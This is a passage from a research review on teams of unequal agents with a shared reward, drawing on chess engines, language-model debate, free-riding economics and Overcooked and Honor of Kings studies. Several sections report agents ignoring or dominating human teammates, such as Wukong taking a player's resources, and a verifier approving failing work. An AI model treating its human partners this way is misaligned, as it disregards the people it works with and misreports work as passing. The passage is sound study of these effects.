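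When the two players were of similar strength, choosing which one's move to play worked well. Against the chess engine Stockfish, Maia alone scored 0.40 and Leela alone scored 0.35, on a scale where 1 means winning every game. The team scored up to 0.50 with an expert manager, a strong version of Stockfish that evaluated both moves, and 0.54 with the trained manager, which received only the position and not the recommended moves.

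The expert knew chess well enough that it would have scored 0.94 playing by itself, but it judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game, when Maia and Leela would actually be choosing the moves. Leela makes the same mistake on the coin-flip team when it starts an attack that Maia can't continue.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with stronger and stronger versions, and strengthened the opponent so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5. Both managers still did better than Leela alone at the smallest gap in skill, but neither did at the two larger gaps.

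Some simple arithmetic shows why choosing gets harder. Suppose the strong adviser is right with probability p and the weak one with probability q, independently. When exactly one of them is right, the manager picks that one with probability d. The team is then right with probability

pq + d [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

which is higher than p only if

d > p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the manager has to pick correctly 69% of the time to match the strong adviser. With q = 0.3, it has to do so 95% of the time. Always following the strong adviser achieves exactly the required rate, so an uncertain manager should do that. Even a perfect manager could add only q(1 − p), which is 8 percentage points in the first case and 3 in the second. A much weaker partner can still contribute, but its few good suggestions are hard to pick out from the many bad ones.

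An approximation to an ideal manager did find good suggestions in the simulated teams by playing out the game after each recommended move and choosing the move with the better result. This manager scored 0.80 with the evenly matched players and still did much better than Leela alone at every skill gap, though it rarely chose the weaker player's move. However, it knew exactly how the opponent would reply, which no real manager would. Almost any second suggestion is useful with that knowledge, so these gains probably overstate how much the weak player has to offer.

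### Language models that have to understand each other

Unlike chess engines on a team, language models can talk to each other, so a strong model could in principle tell a weaker partner what to do and correct the partner's mistakes. The experiments in this part and the next paired models that were already trained, without training them to work together. They therefore show how unequal partners behave at first, but not how training on a shared reward would change that behavior.

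Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave pairs of models a 36-square maze. Each model received a map with about half the squares hidden, and both had to agree on every move. The score was the share of the shortest route that the pair completed. Because each model held information the other lacked, a strong model couldn't solve the maze alone. Most models scored lower when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both maps, so some of the loss in pairs comes from having to collaborate.

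OpenAI's o3 and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini could both solve mazes alone. As a pair, they scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did, both lower than the score for two copies of o3. When o3 opened, it specified a coordinate system, described its map and asked for the missing squares. When gpt-4.1-mini opened, it explained the map's symbols but not how to refer to positions. In one such conversation, o3 partly copied its partner's style and planned one step at a time instead of first working out the whole map.

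When o3 wrote only the opening message and two weak models continued the conversation, the weak models did substantially better. The longer the weak models had talked before o3 joined, the less it helped. Some capable models drop toward a weaker partner's level, but Grok-3-mini kept its score high with weaker partners, partly because it challenged their wrong moves.

A strong model's guidance can even make a weak model do worse. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, compared pairs drawn from two strong models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and two very small ones with between one and three billion parameters. In the mixed pairs, the strong model guided the weak one. The figures are average percentages:

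| Task | Two strong models | Two weak models | Strong and weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.0 | 52.0 | 45.0 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 79.0 | 40.0 | 36.5 |
| Vehicle routing | 83.0 | 69.3 | 65.0 |

Wang and colleagues attribute this to overload, with the weak model ignoring or misreading parts of a complicated plan. That is plausible, and it resembles Maia's trouble in following up Leela's moves, but the scores alone can't confirm it. Their worked example doesn't help much either. It asks for the area of a rectangle that is 8 cm long and 3 cm narrower than it is long. The correct answer is 40, but the guided weak model answered 25 and the pair of weak models answered 64. Wang and colleagues improved the results by estimating how confused the weak model was from its wording and adjusting the guidance to match, from a quick check to step-by-step instructions.

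A strong model can't always make up for a weak partner by explaining better, because the weak model may have to carry out the work, as it did here. But the jointly trained OLMo and Qwen models matched two strong models on one mathematics benchmark, perhaps because training let them divide the work differently.

### Experts who give way

Several models can also answer the same question and then discuss it. This is close to a substitutable task, but the discussion may lead the best model to abandon a correct answer.

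The clearest evidence comes from *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026). Teams of four models ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon, and one model, the expert, had received the official reasoning about each item. After four rounds of discussion, the team's ranking had 79% more error than the expert's own. Telling the team which model was the expert didn't help, and the team's ranking then had 82% more error. The other models tended to propose compromises between the expert's ranking and their own, and teams that compromised more did worse. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert.

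The same habit of averaging everyone's views protected teams from a saboteur. The results barely changed when one member was told to push for the worst possible ranking. Averaging limits the influence of a group's best and worst members alike. Some compromise may be sensible if a team can't tell an expert from a saboteur, but these teams kept compromising after learning who the expert was.

On ordinary benchmarks the case is weaker than the title suggests. Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell short by 6.3% to 41.1%, but they measured this against a hypothetical team that always uses a right answer if any member has one. The best single model is a fairer comparison:

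| Benchmark | Team | Team told who is best on each question | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 |
| SimpleQA | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 |
| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 |

On five benchmarks of 100 questions each, the team scored about the same as its best member except on MATH-500, where it scored 10.5 points lower. With information about which member was best on each question, the team beat the best single model on four of the five. That information isn't available in practice, but the result shows that the weaker models could answer some questions the strongest one couldn't.

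Experiments with debate also suggest that a weak partner can hold a strong one back. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) reports that one common form of debate works well between models of similar ability but does not beat the stronger model when their abilities differ a lot. The strong model tends to give up its correct judgement to reach agreement. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), debate always lowered accuracy on a set of common-sense questions, and it could do harm even when strong models outnumbered weak ones.

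Weak models may be even more likely to give way. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), the strong gemini-2.5-flash corrected a wrong consensus in 34.4% of cases, while the smaller flash-lite did so in only 3.6% in one team. The study also found that teammates corrected their mistakes less often after reading a strong model's reasoning (80%) than a weaker model's (93%). This gap may be a poor measure of the explanations' quality, because a strong model's teammates are weaker on average.

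### Does a better agent gain less from a team?

If a strong agent has less to gain from partners, teams should help most on tasks where a single agent does badly. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on software and data tasks with three roles. A planner reads the full requirements, an executor edits the files, and a verifier decides whether to accept the result. The operating system enforces these limits, so no agent can do another role's job. In the main comparison, Gemini 3 Flash filled every role, so the partners differed in information and available actions but not in skill. They received no joint training.

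Over 155 tasks, the team did about as well as a single agent with full access. The team scored 15.7 points higher on the fifth of tasks where the single agent scored lowest and 8.8 points higher on the next fifth, but 6.8 to 10.1 points lower on each of the other three.

Some of this pattern would appear even if teams made no difference, because Kim and colleagues sorted the tasks by the same solo scores that they then compared with the team's. If the single agent and the team each had a 50% chance of success on every task, the tasks on which the single agent got lucky would end up in the top group, where the team's average of 50% would look like a loss. In the bottom group, where the single agent was unlucky, the same 50% would look like a gain. Sorting by a separate set of solo runs would remove this effect.

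The effect of working as a team varied across models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 points, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 gained only 2.2. But several of the weakest models did worse in teams, mainly because they made tool-use errors or ran out of room for text. A model seems to need a certain level of competence to benefit from a team.

The verifier was the team's weakest member. In tests with mixed models, verifiers that gave a verdict approved 49% of the submissions that failed an automatic check. In the main comparison, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. An unreliable agent with authority can therefore hold a team back even when all the agents run on the same model.

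### Training with the weak partner present

Training on the team's result should solve at least part of the problem. Leela learned by playing against itself, so it evaluates a position by what an equally strong player could do with it. If it instead learns from games in which Maia makes half the team's moves, attacks that Maia can't finish will win less often. The policy gradient will then make those attacks less likely, without anyone having to specify what Maia finds difficult.

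The tuned engine is a direct test, and its gain was real but small. Eight training runs produced win shares between 53.5% and 56.0%. The untrained look-ahead engine did much better in the coin-flip format, but it had a model of Maia, while the tuned engine had to learn about Maia from games. Hamade and colleagues found no sign that the tuned engine's moves improved Maia's next move. The tuned engine seems to have gained mainly by steering the game into different kinds of positions many moves ahead.

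Learning to predict both teammates' moves, including Maia's bad ones, made the tuned engine a better teammate but a worse player. A version that learned only from Leela's moves, on a larger set of games, scored 36.5% against Leela in ordinary chess, nearly three times the standard tuned engine's score, but only 52% in the coin-flip format. This tradeoff is partly a result of the training method, since learning from the result of the game doesn't require imitating anyone.

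A weak partner can also harm a strong model's learning when the two don't share a reward. In *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), unequal language models learn from each other's attempts at mathematics problems, but each is graded on separate answers and later works alone. When a strong and a weaker version of a four-billion-parameter model simply pooled their attempts, the strong one's average accuracy fell from 78.9% to 69.1%, and the weaker one's fell too.

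One cause is a baseline averaged over both models. If the strong model solves 80% of problems and the weak one 40%, the pooled average is 60%, so the strong model's ordinary attempts score above the baseline and the weak model's score below it. Scaling the partner's rewards by the ratio of the two models' abilities corrects this. In this example, doubling the weak model's rewards brings the strong model's baseline back to 80%. With this correction, and with less weight on the weaker model's attempts among other changes, the strong model benefited from those attempts and reached 81.8%, while the weaker one rose from 63.5% to 75.5%.

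The weak partner can also be the one that learns. In *Compositional RL*, Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.6 27B alongside three larger, frozen models. The models either merged the best of their candidate answers, debated, or answered in parallel and selected an answer. Qwen's reward was the quality of the system's final answer, whether or not Qwen's own contribution was right.

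Feng and colleagues first considered paying Qwen only for the difference it made, by subtracting b, the score the other models would get without it. But b cancels out, as it did for Li and colleagues' Thinker, when training compares each attempt's reward R with the average for that question:

(R − b) − average(R − b) = R − average(R)

With frozen partners, the plain shared reward therefore gives the same updates as this form of counterfactual credit, at a lower cost.

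Training Qwen on the system's result improved on the untrained system in all 24 combinations of eight tasks and three ways of working together, and it gave the best system in 21 of them. The average gain was between 4.0 and 5.4 points. Training Qwen to be right on its own usually helped the system too. But on one set of multilingual questions, it raised Qwen's solo score by 6.2 points and lowered the system's by 3.6. On a set of olympiad problems that Qwen had not trained on, two versions of solo training lowered the system's score by 20 and 25 points, while training on the system's result raised it by 7.5.

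After training on the system's result, Qwen also did better alone in 21 of 24 cases, by 5.3 points on average, so it didn't become lazy even though its partners were larger. The relative gains were largest on tasks where the system still did badly, such as writing fast code for graphics chips, and smallest on question sets where it already scored above 80%. This fits the idea that a weak agent learns little when its partners nearly always succeed. But stronger partners didn't always reduce the gain. Even GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 left Qwen plenty of failures to learn from on the chip-programming task, where training with them added 8.0 points, compared with 3.9 with the original partners.

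A shared reward therefore seems to be enough to make one agent more useful to the partners it trains with. It is less clear whether this extends to other partners. Feng and colleagues' model remained useful under two ways of working together that it hadn't been trained on. The tuned chess engine was less reliable with new partners. Its team scored only 44% when the partner was a weakened version of Stockfish that was about as good as Maia but played in a different style. In hand and brain, an engine tuned for the weaker Maia scored 37.5% with a better Maia, which didn't fall for the same traps. An engine tuned for the better Maia did fine with the weaker one.

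Training with a reliable partner can also teach an agent to leave too much of the work to that partner. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making each agent prepare for its partner to behave somewhat worse than expected. In the paper's example, two robots push an object and each is penalized for its own effort. Each ordinarily supplies a third of the force needed to reach the target, but supplies more as the robots become more cautious about each other, up to half and beyond. In the paper's experiments, agents trained this way worked more reliably with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with independent PPO. The effort penalties are individual here, so part of the free-riding comes from a conflict of interest that a purely shared reward wouldn't create.

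Maia never improves in the chess teams, while the strong models never adapt in Feng and colleagues' system. If both sides learned at once, a strong agent could raise the team's score by avoiding whatever its partner found difficult. The partner would then get no practice at it, like the weaker soccer player.

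## Can an agent exploit a partner whose reward it shares?

Agents with a shared reward can exploit each other only through costs or aims that the reward leaves out. Let R be the shared reward, cᵢ any cost that falls on agent i alone, such as effort, and Uᵢ the agent's overall payoff:

Uᵢ = R − cᵢ

An agent can gain at its partner's expense even if it has no private cost of its own. Suppose a strong agent is trained only to maximize the shared reward R and chooses between two plans. Plan A succeeds 91% of the time and requires 0.5 units of effort from its partner, while plan B succeeds 90% of the time and requires 0.1. If each agent receives a reward of 1 for success, the strong agent gains 0.01 on average by choosing plan A. The partner also gains 0.01 in reward but loses 0.4 to extra effort. The strong agent still chooses plan A because R doesn't count the partner's effort.

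### A weak agent that lets the strong one work

A weak agent can also take advantage of a strong one. Suppose each agent receives a reward of 1 if the task succeeds and loses 0.2 if it makes an effort. The strong agent succeeds with probability 0.9 and the weak one with probability 0.3, independently, and the task succeeds if either agent does.

| Who works | Chance of success | Strong agent's payoff | Weak agent's payoff | Total |
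|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| Only the strong agent | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| Only the weak agent | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strong agent does better by working, whatever its partner does. The weak agent can therefore rest, which saves it 0.20 in effort and lowers its reward by only 0.03. The strong agent also loses 0.03, so the weak agent is free-riding, but only mildly, because the strong agent still gets the 0.70 it would get with no partner.

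The outcome is also efficient, because the weak agent's effort would add 0.03 to each agent's reward, or 0.06 in total, which is less than the 0.2 penalty for making the effort.

Free-riding is more wasteful when the partner is less capable. If the strong agent succeeds only 60% of the time, the weak agent's effort adds 0.12 to each agent's reward. That is less than the 0.2 the weak agent loses by working, so it rests. The pair is then 0.04 worse off, because the effort would have added 0.24 in total. In general, if the strong agent succeeds with probability p and the weak agent with probability q, the weak agent works only if (1 − p)q exceeds what it loses by working, while the pair gains whenever 2(1 − p)q does.

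Many simulated agents aren't penalized for effort. A weak agent without that penalty should work even for an extra 0.03, so if it idles, there must be another cause, such as a weak learning signal or a tendency to get in its partner's way.

### When resting becomes a loss

Resting looks worse if the weak agent could learn from working. Suppose that ten tasks of practice would raise its success rate from 0.3 to 0.8, with all the improvement coming at the end. Working alongside a partner that succeeds 90% of the time would still not be worthwhile, because the weak agent's effort would add 0.16 to the agents' combined expected reward, less than the 0.2 subtracted for that effort. But the skill is valuable if the strong agent is sometimes absent. Each time the weak agent works alone, its higher success rate adds 0.5 to each agent's expected reward, or 1 in total.

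Practice lowers the pair's reward from 1.60 to 1.46 per task, a loss of 1.4 over ten tasks. The pair therefore does better if the weak agent practises rather than rests, provided the strong agent will miss at least two later tasks. But the weak agent gives up 0.17 per practice task, or 1.7 altogether, and gains only 0.5 for each task its partner misses, so it will practise voluntarily only if the strong agent will miss at least four.

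If the strong agent will miss two or three tasks, the weak agent rests even though the pair would gain from practice. When the strong agent will miss two, practice would leave the weak agent 0.7 worse off and the strong agent 1.3 better off. Both would be better off if the strong agent gave its partner 1.0 of its reward to practise, but simulated teammates usually have no way to transfer reward to each other.

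The strong agent can also exploit the weak one by denying it practice. Suppose the weak agent will soon join another team, where the skills it gains from practice would earn it an extra 2 in reward, but its attempts slightly lower the current team's success rate. If the strong agent takes over every task, it gains a little reward, while the weak agent loses a much larger private benefit.

### Landowners and pigs

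The economist Mancur Olson described a similar pattern among people. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, considers groups whose members all benefit from a good that any of them can buy, such as lower property taxes. Member i receives a fraction Fᵢ of the group's gain V, and buys more of the good until its own extra gain equals the extra cost:

Fᵢ × dV/dT = dC/dT

A large landowner saves more from a tax cut than a cottager does, so the landowner is willing to pay for more lobbying. Once the landowner has paid, the cottager gets the tax cut for free and has no reason to contribute. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, although he regretted the word's moral overtones. The group also ends up with too little lobbying, because the landowner ignores what the cottager would gain from more of it.

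Olson used "great" to mean having a large stake rather than being highly skilled. Agents with a shared reward have equal stakes, so his argument doesn't apply to them directly. The strong agent in the example does the work because its effort achieves more. Still, the burden falls on one member in both cases, and Olson's encyclopaedia article *collective action* (2008) reports the same imbalance in military alliances and cartels.

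A large member might threaten to contribute less unless the small one helps. Olson thought such threats usually weren't credible, because the large member would lose more if it carried them out. In the worked example, the weak agent would lose more. If it had to take over from the strong agent, its payoff would fall from 0.90 to 0.10, while the strong agent's would fall from 0.70 to 0.30. But the threat still isn't credible, because the strong agent is always better off working.

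The threat becomes credible if the strong agent gives up enough by working on the shared task. Suppose working lowers its payoff by 0.7 because it has valuable work elsewhere, and it can make itself unavailable before its partner decides what to do. The weak agent then does best to work alone, even though it does the job badly and the strong agent does it well. The strong agent gains 0.1, getting 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it would get by working, while the weak agent loses 0.8, getting 0.1 instead of 0.9.

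An experiment with pigs provides a more literal example of the small exploiting the great. Baldwin and Meese (1979) put a large, dominant pig and a small one in a cage with a lever at one end and a food dispenser at the other. A pig that pressed the lever had to run to the food, and the other pig got there first. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Dominated Strategies & Iterative Removal*, a game theory lecture, illustrate the situation with 10 units of food and a cost of 2 for pressing:

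| | Large pig presses | Large pig waits |
|---|---|---|
| Small pig presses | Small 1, large 5 | Small −1, large 9 |
| Small pig waits | Small 4, large 4 | Both 0 |

The small pig does better by waiting whether or not the large pig presses, so the large pig has to press or go hungry. In the illustrative payoffs from Crawford's (2008) lecture notes, *Economics 142*, the small pig gets 5 and the large one 3 when only the large one presses, so the weaker animal gets more.

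The real pigs behaved much as the game predicts. According to Jackson and colleagues, after ten tests the large pigs pressed the lever 75 times per 15 minutes when alone and 105 times when with a small pig. The small pigs pressed 70 times when alone but only 5 times when with a large pig. They could work the lever, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the drop.

Crawford's explanation is that the small pig is too weak to push the large one away from the food, so it gets almost nothing for pressing. The small pig can live off the large pig's work because the large pig dominates access to the food.

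But the pigs don't have a shared reward, because food that one eats is gone for the other. In the lecture's game, the pigs' payoffs total 8 if only one presses, whichever it is, and 6 if both press. If each pig were rewarded with that total, they would still want only one of them to press, but neither would care which.

### Dividing a reward and copying it

People who work in teams often divide their earnings, which creates a problem that a shared reward avoids. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analyses free-riding by team members. Moral hazard here means that a worker can put in less effort because others bear some of the cost. In the model, as Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets it out, pay can depend only on the team's total output x. Each member i receives a share sᵢ(x), and the shares have to add up to the output:

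Σ sᵢ(x) = x

A worker has the right incentive if their pay rises by the full value of anything extra they produce. But when a team's output rises by 1, its members' total pay can rise by only 1, so they can't each receive the full increase. Suppose two workers split their output equally, and one could do a job that produces 10 but takes effort worth 6. That worker would receive only 5, so they would leave the job undone.

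With a shared reward in the sense used here, the worker would receive all 10 and do the job. A training program can give every agent the full reward because the reward is just a number it can copy. A firm that did this with two workers would have to pay out twice what it earned.

Holmstrom's remedy for firms is a principal, someone outside the team who runs a pay scheme that doesn't have to balance its budget. The principal can pay the whole team well if it reaches a target and keep the money if it doesn't. Everyone then loses pay if someone slacks and the team misses the target, but pay also becomes risky. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, notes that this remedy doesn't generally produce the best effort levels when workers dislike risk. He also describes a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member for a bad result and can produce the best effort levels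 in more situations than any other contract that balances the budget.

The weak agent in the example still rests because it bears its own effort cost, even though every agent receives the full reward. Whether resting is wasteful depends on what the reward represents. With a partner that succeeds 60% of the time, the weak agent's effort adds 0.12 to each agent's reward. If those rewards are real benefits to two people, the effort is worth 0.24 in total and resting is a mistake. If they are copies of a training signal for a single result that someone else wants, the effort is worth only 0.12, which is less than its cost, so resting is correct.

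### Mixed teams in a garment factory

Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003), in *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity*, studied a garment plant that moved over three years from paying workers for their own output to paying teams for their joint output. Productivity rose by 14% on average, although one might expect from Holmstrom's argument that pooled pay would lower it, especially if less able workers can rely on the others' work. The gain was largest for the earliest teams and shrank as more workers joined.

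The more productive workers tended to join teams first, even though many of them earned less as a result. Among teams with the same average ability, those with a wider mix of abilities produced more. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that team members learned from each other, and that the most able workers could bargain for more effort from the rest. Both explanations fit the practice example, where the strong agent gains when its partner improves and would give something up to make that happen.

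The able workers who earned less were subsidising their teammates financially, as Olson would predict. But they joined by choice, so they presumably liked something else about working in a team. The plant changed how people worked together as well as how it paid them, and the teams that formed first may have been the ones most likely to succeed. So the study is good evidence that pooled pay doesn't always lead to damaging free-riding in unequal teams, but it can't isolate the effect of pooled pay.

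*Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers* (Freeman, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment that separates the effects of pay and teamwork more clearly. Participants worked on independent tasks where each person's output was identifiable. Teams that shared their earnings equally produced more than teams whose members were paid for their own output or teams whose best performer took everything. An earlier version of the paper attributes the gain to the less able workers, who worked harder under equal sharing, possibly because they would have felt guilty about letting their partners down. However, when participants could choose, they preferred individual pay to equal sharing.

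The shared reward also leaves out guilt. A person who feels bad about resting incurs a private penalty for it, and in the worked example a penalty above 0.17 would be enough to make the weak agent work. Simulated agents have no such penalty unless someone adds one, so a simulated weak agent may free-ride more readily than a person would.

### A partner that gets dragged along

Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simulated example of domination. In a task called Compromise, two agents are physically tied together, and each has its own landmark to reach. An agent may have to pull its partner away from the partner's landmark to get to its own.

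Roy trained the agents with a method called TeamReg, which *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had introduced. Each agent maximises its own expected reward plus two bonuses:

objective = own reward + λ₁ × (how well it predicts its partner) + λ₂ × (how well its partner predicts it)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the bonuses. The idea is that teammates who can predict each other should find it easier to coordinate, and TeamReg did help in two other tasks, in which agents had to spread out over landmarks or bounce a ball toward a target. But in Compromise, one agent learned to drag a docile partner along. The average reward per agent over ten runs was:

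| Training method | Average reward in Compromise |
|---|---|
| Lowe and colleagues' method | 18.1 |
| With a bonus for predicting the partner | 12.9 |
| With both bonuses (TeamReg) | 8.8 |
| With a coach that helps the agents switch behaviour together | 31.1 |

The average reward fell by half, so the agent that gave way was not doing so for the good of the team. A plausible explanation is that a partner that doesn't resist is easy to predict, so the bonus for being predictable can reward giving in. But that bonus can't have caused the whole drop, because more than half of it appeared when agents were rewarded only for predicting their partners.

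The agents had individual rewards and conflicting goals, so this case isn't evidence that a shared reward leads to domination. If each had instead received the sum of both agents' rewards, the partner's loss from being dragged away from its landmark would have lowered the dragging agent's reward by the same amount. The case does show that a training bonus meant to improve teamwork can make one agent submissive, even without any obvious difference in ability. A similar bonus added to a shared reward might also encourage passivity, but the experiment doesn't test that.

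### Which claims follow from shared reward?

A shared reward doesn't guarantee that the strong will carry, dominate or exploit the weak. Carrying and domination can arise without any conflict of interest, while exploitation can't:

| Claim | Possible if agents care only about the shared reward? | What makes it happen |
|---|---|---|
| The strong agent carries the weak one | Yes | The weak agent's help adds little or does harm, or its learning signal is too weak |
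| The strong agent dominates the weak one | Yes | The team earns more when the strong agent has the decisions, resources or roles |
| The weak agent exploits the strong one | No | The weak agent can save private effort while the strong one still has reason to work |
| The strong agent exploits the weak one | No | The strong agent gains from a plan that imposes private costs on its partner, or can leave it with the work |

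For example, if a team has one computer, and the strong agent succeeds with it 90% of the time and the weak agent 30%, a shared reward favours always giving the computer to the strong agent. This is domination, but it harms the weak agent only if that agent had its own use for the computer or needed the practice. The same is true of a game agent that takes supplies from a human teammate. Rewarding only the agent whose answer a router picks, by contrast, gives agents a reason to dominate even when the team doesn't benefit.

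## Do agents trained on team score cooperate with people?

Agents trained on a team's score cooperate with people fairly well when neither player can do the task alone, but often ignore them when one player can. They may ignore people because the score leaves out something their human partner wants, or because they have never practised with anyone who plays like a person. Only the first reason is a problem with shared reward itself, and few experiments separate the two.

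### Cooperation that a cook can skip

*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two players make onion soup. Each soup takes three onions and a dish, and each delivery earns the team 20 points. One kitchen requires cooperation because a counter separates the players and they have to pass ingredients across it. In the other, cooperation is optional. Passing onions over a central counter is quicker, but one player can also walk around it and do the whole job while the other stands idle. The players' work is therefore complementary in the first kitchen and nearly substitutable in the second.

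Their measure of cooperation counts how often one player's action makes the other's next step possible. It describes each action by the facts it needs, pre(a), and the facts it makes true, add(a). An earlier action by player j and a later one by player i are interdependent if

add(aⱼ) ⊆ pre(aᵢ)

For example, putting an onion on the counter lets the partner pick it up. The exchange is constructive if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the players haven't just passed it back and forth.

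Biswas and colleagues tested four agents built for zero-shot cooperation, called COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP. Each method uses self-play to create a varied set of artificial partners, then trains one agent to score well with partners from that set. None of them trains with people. In the final study, 31 university students each played 16 rounds with these agents. The table shows average scores, constructive exchanges per soup, and the share of people's openings that the agent didn't take up. An opening is an action that could let the partner take the next step.

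| Agent | Optional: score | Optional: exchanges per soup | Optional: openings missed | Required: score | Required: exchanges per soup | Required: openings missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 0.5 | 70% | 56.9 | 4.0 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.4 | 82% | 44.1 | 3.9 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 0.7 | 81% | 60.6 | 4.0 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.9 | 98% | 35.3 | 4.0 | 37% |

Some of these openings may not have been invitations to cooperate, since a player might put an onion down just to free their hands. But all four agents missed far more openings where cooperation was optional than where it was required.

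Team score was strongly correlated with constructive exchanges in the required kitchen (r = 0.81) and only weakly in the optional one (r = 0.19). The strong correlation is largely built into the task, because players in the required kitchen can't make a soup without getting three onions and a dish from the other side. The averages come to about four exchanges per soup with every agent.

In the optional kitchen, there was less than one constructive exchange per soup. Players may still have made some soups together, because the measure may miss two cooks who each carry onions to the same pot. But the score is a poor measure of how a team worked. When the agents played with copies of themselves in that kitchen, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE had about 10 constructive exchanges and HSP had fewer than 2.

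Agents that ignore a partner can also score poorly. In another test, a scripted partner in the optional kitchen only put onions on the counter for the agent to use. COLE scored 36 and MEP 43, each averaging less than one constructive exchange. HSP and FCP used none of the onions and scored zero. It isn't clear why they didn't make soup by themselves.

The students didn't seem to mind much. In the optional kitchen, they rated their partners 3.33 out of 5 on average for responding to their attempts to cooperate, slightly above neutral. Questionnaires alone could miss the problem, because not all of the students were trying to cooperate, and a player who prefers to work alone may be happy with a partner who does the same.

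Biswas and colleagues attribute the agents' behaviour to shadowed equilibria, because agents in training rarely explore the plans that need both players. As a remedy, they tried adding a bonus to the reward:

new reward = task reward + 0.3 × reward for constructive exchanges

The researchers trained versions of FCP, MEP and HSP with and without the bonus for five million steps. Constructive exchanges rose steadily with the bonus and hardly increased without it, while the task score stayed about the same. The bonus could encourage a player to hand over an onion that it could have carried more quickly itself, but the similar task scores suggest that this wasn't a serious problem. The researchers haven't yet tested these agents with people.

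### Who did the work?

The students' experiment didn't deliberately vary skill or report how much work each player did. A good score in the optional kitchen may therefore come from an agent doing most of the work for a beginner, or from a person doing most of it.

In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) counted each player's deliveries in a small Overcooked kitchen where the agent could do most of the task alone. They trained the agent by self-play, and two copies of it delivered about 7.5 dishes per round. Over 20 rounds, 18 pairs of people steadily improved, while the scores of 23 people who played with the agent stayed flat and well below those of the two copies. McDonald and Gonzalez think these people probably kept learning too, but that the agent's high skill hid their progress.

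The people gradually delivered a larger share of the dishes, but the team's total did not visibly change. They seem to have preferred delivering soup to putting onions in the pot. Because only the last step is counted, a person who delivers a soup that the agent cooked gets all the credit. Pairing the agent with someone who stands still would show how much the people added. McDonald and Gonzalez describe their study as a proof of concept for their software, so it is only suggestive.

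Idle time is also easy to misread. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026), language models controlled a robot and a simulated human doing household tasks together. The robot usually finished its share first, but only the simulated human could clean things, fill them or switch them on, so the robot sometimes had nothing useful left to do. Neither agent had trained on a shared reward, and no real people took part.

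Researchers often reduce the gap in ability before testing agents with people. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports an Overcooked study with 119 people in which the agents could act only as often as an average human player. An agent that modelled its partner's strategy scored higher than two other strong agents, and people found it more trustworthy than one of them. Slowing the agents down is sensible for a test of cooperation, but it removes some of the difference in ability between agents and people. Without the limit, an agent might finish each job before its partner could reach it.

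### An agent that takes its partner's monsters

The clearest case of an agent dominating people comes from Honor of Kings, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Wukong, an agent that can beat strong human players, learned the game in teams made up only of agents. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 30 people each played on a team with four agents. Half of them were among the top 1% of players, and the rest were among the top 30%.

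Wukong often paid little attention to its human teammates. In one recorded game, it left a player without support during an attack that could have been a personal highlight. In another, it competed with a player for a monster that provides resources, and the player didn't get them. One participant reported feeling "isolated and undervalued".

This is imperfect evidence about shared reward because Wukong's reward included points for its own gold, kills and attacks on monsters. Those points gave it a reason to take a monster from a teammate even when the team gained nothing. A purely shared reward would remove that reason, but it would still encourage Wukong to take the monster when it could use the resources better than the teammate could.

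People also wanted things that don't help a team win. When Gao and colleagues asked participants about their goals, the most popular, ahead of winning, was a high MVP score, a rating of individual performance. Participants also wanted to take part in more fights, have more highlights (such as killing two or more enemies in quick succession) and collect more resources.

### Rewarding what the person gains

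The obvious remedy is to add the person's goals to the agent's reward:

objective = expected task reward + α × expected reward for the person's goals

Gao and colleagues tried this, and the agent learned to follow its human teammate around for the whole game. It raised the teammate's scores in simulation, but the team's win rate fell so far that the researchers didn't test this version with people.

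They blame credit assignment. A good player achieves some goals without help, and the simple method rewards the agent for those too. Their own method therefore tries to reward the agent only for what it adds:

1. Wukong, with its behaviour frozen, plays alongside a computer model that stands in for a human player. A network learns to predict, from any situation, how fully the player will achieve their goals. This is the baseline.
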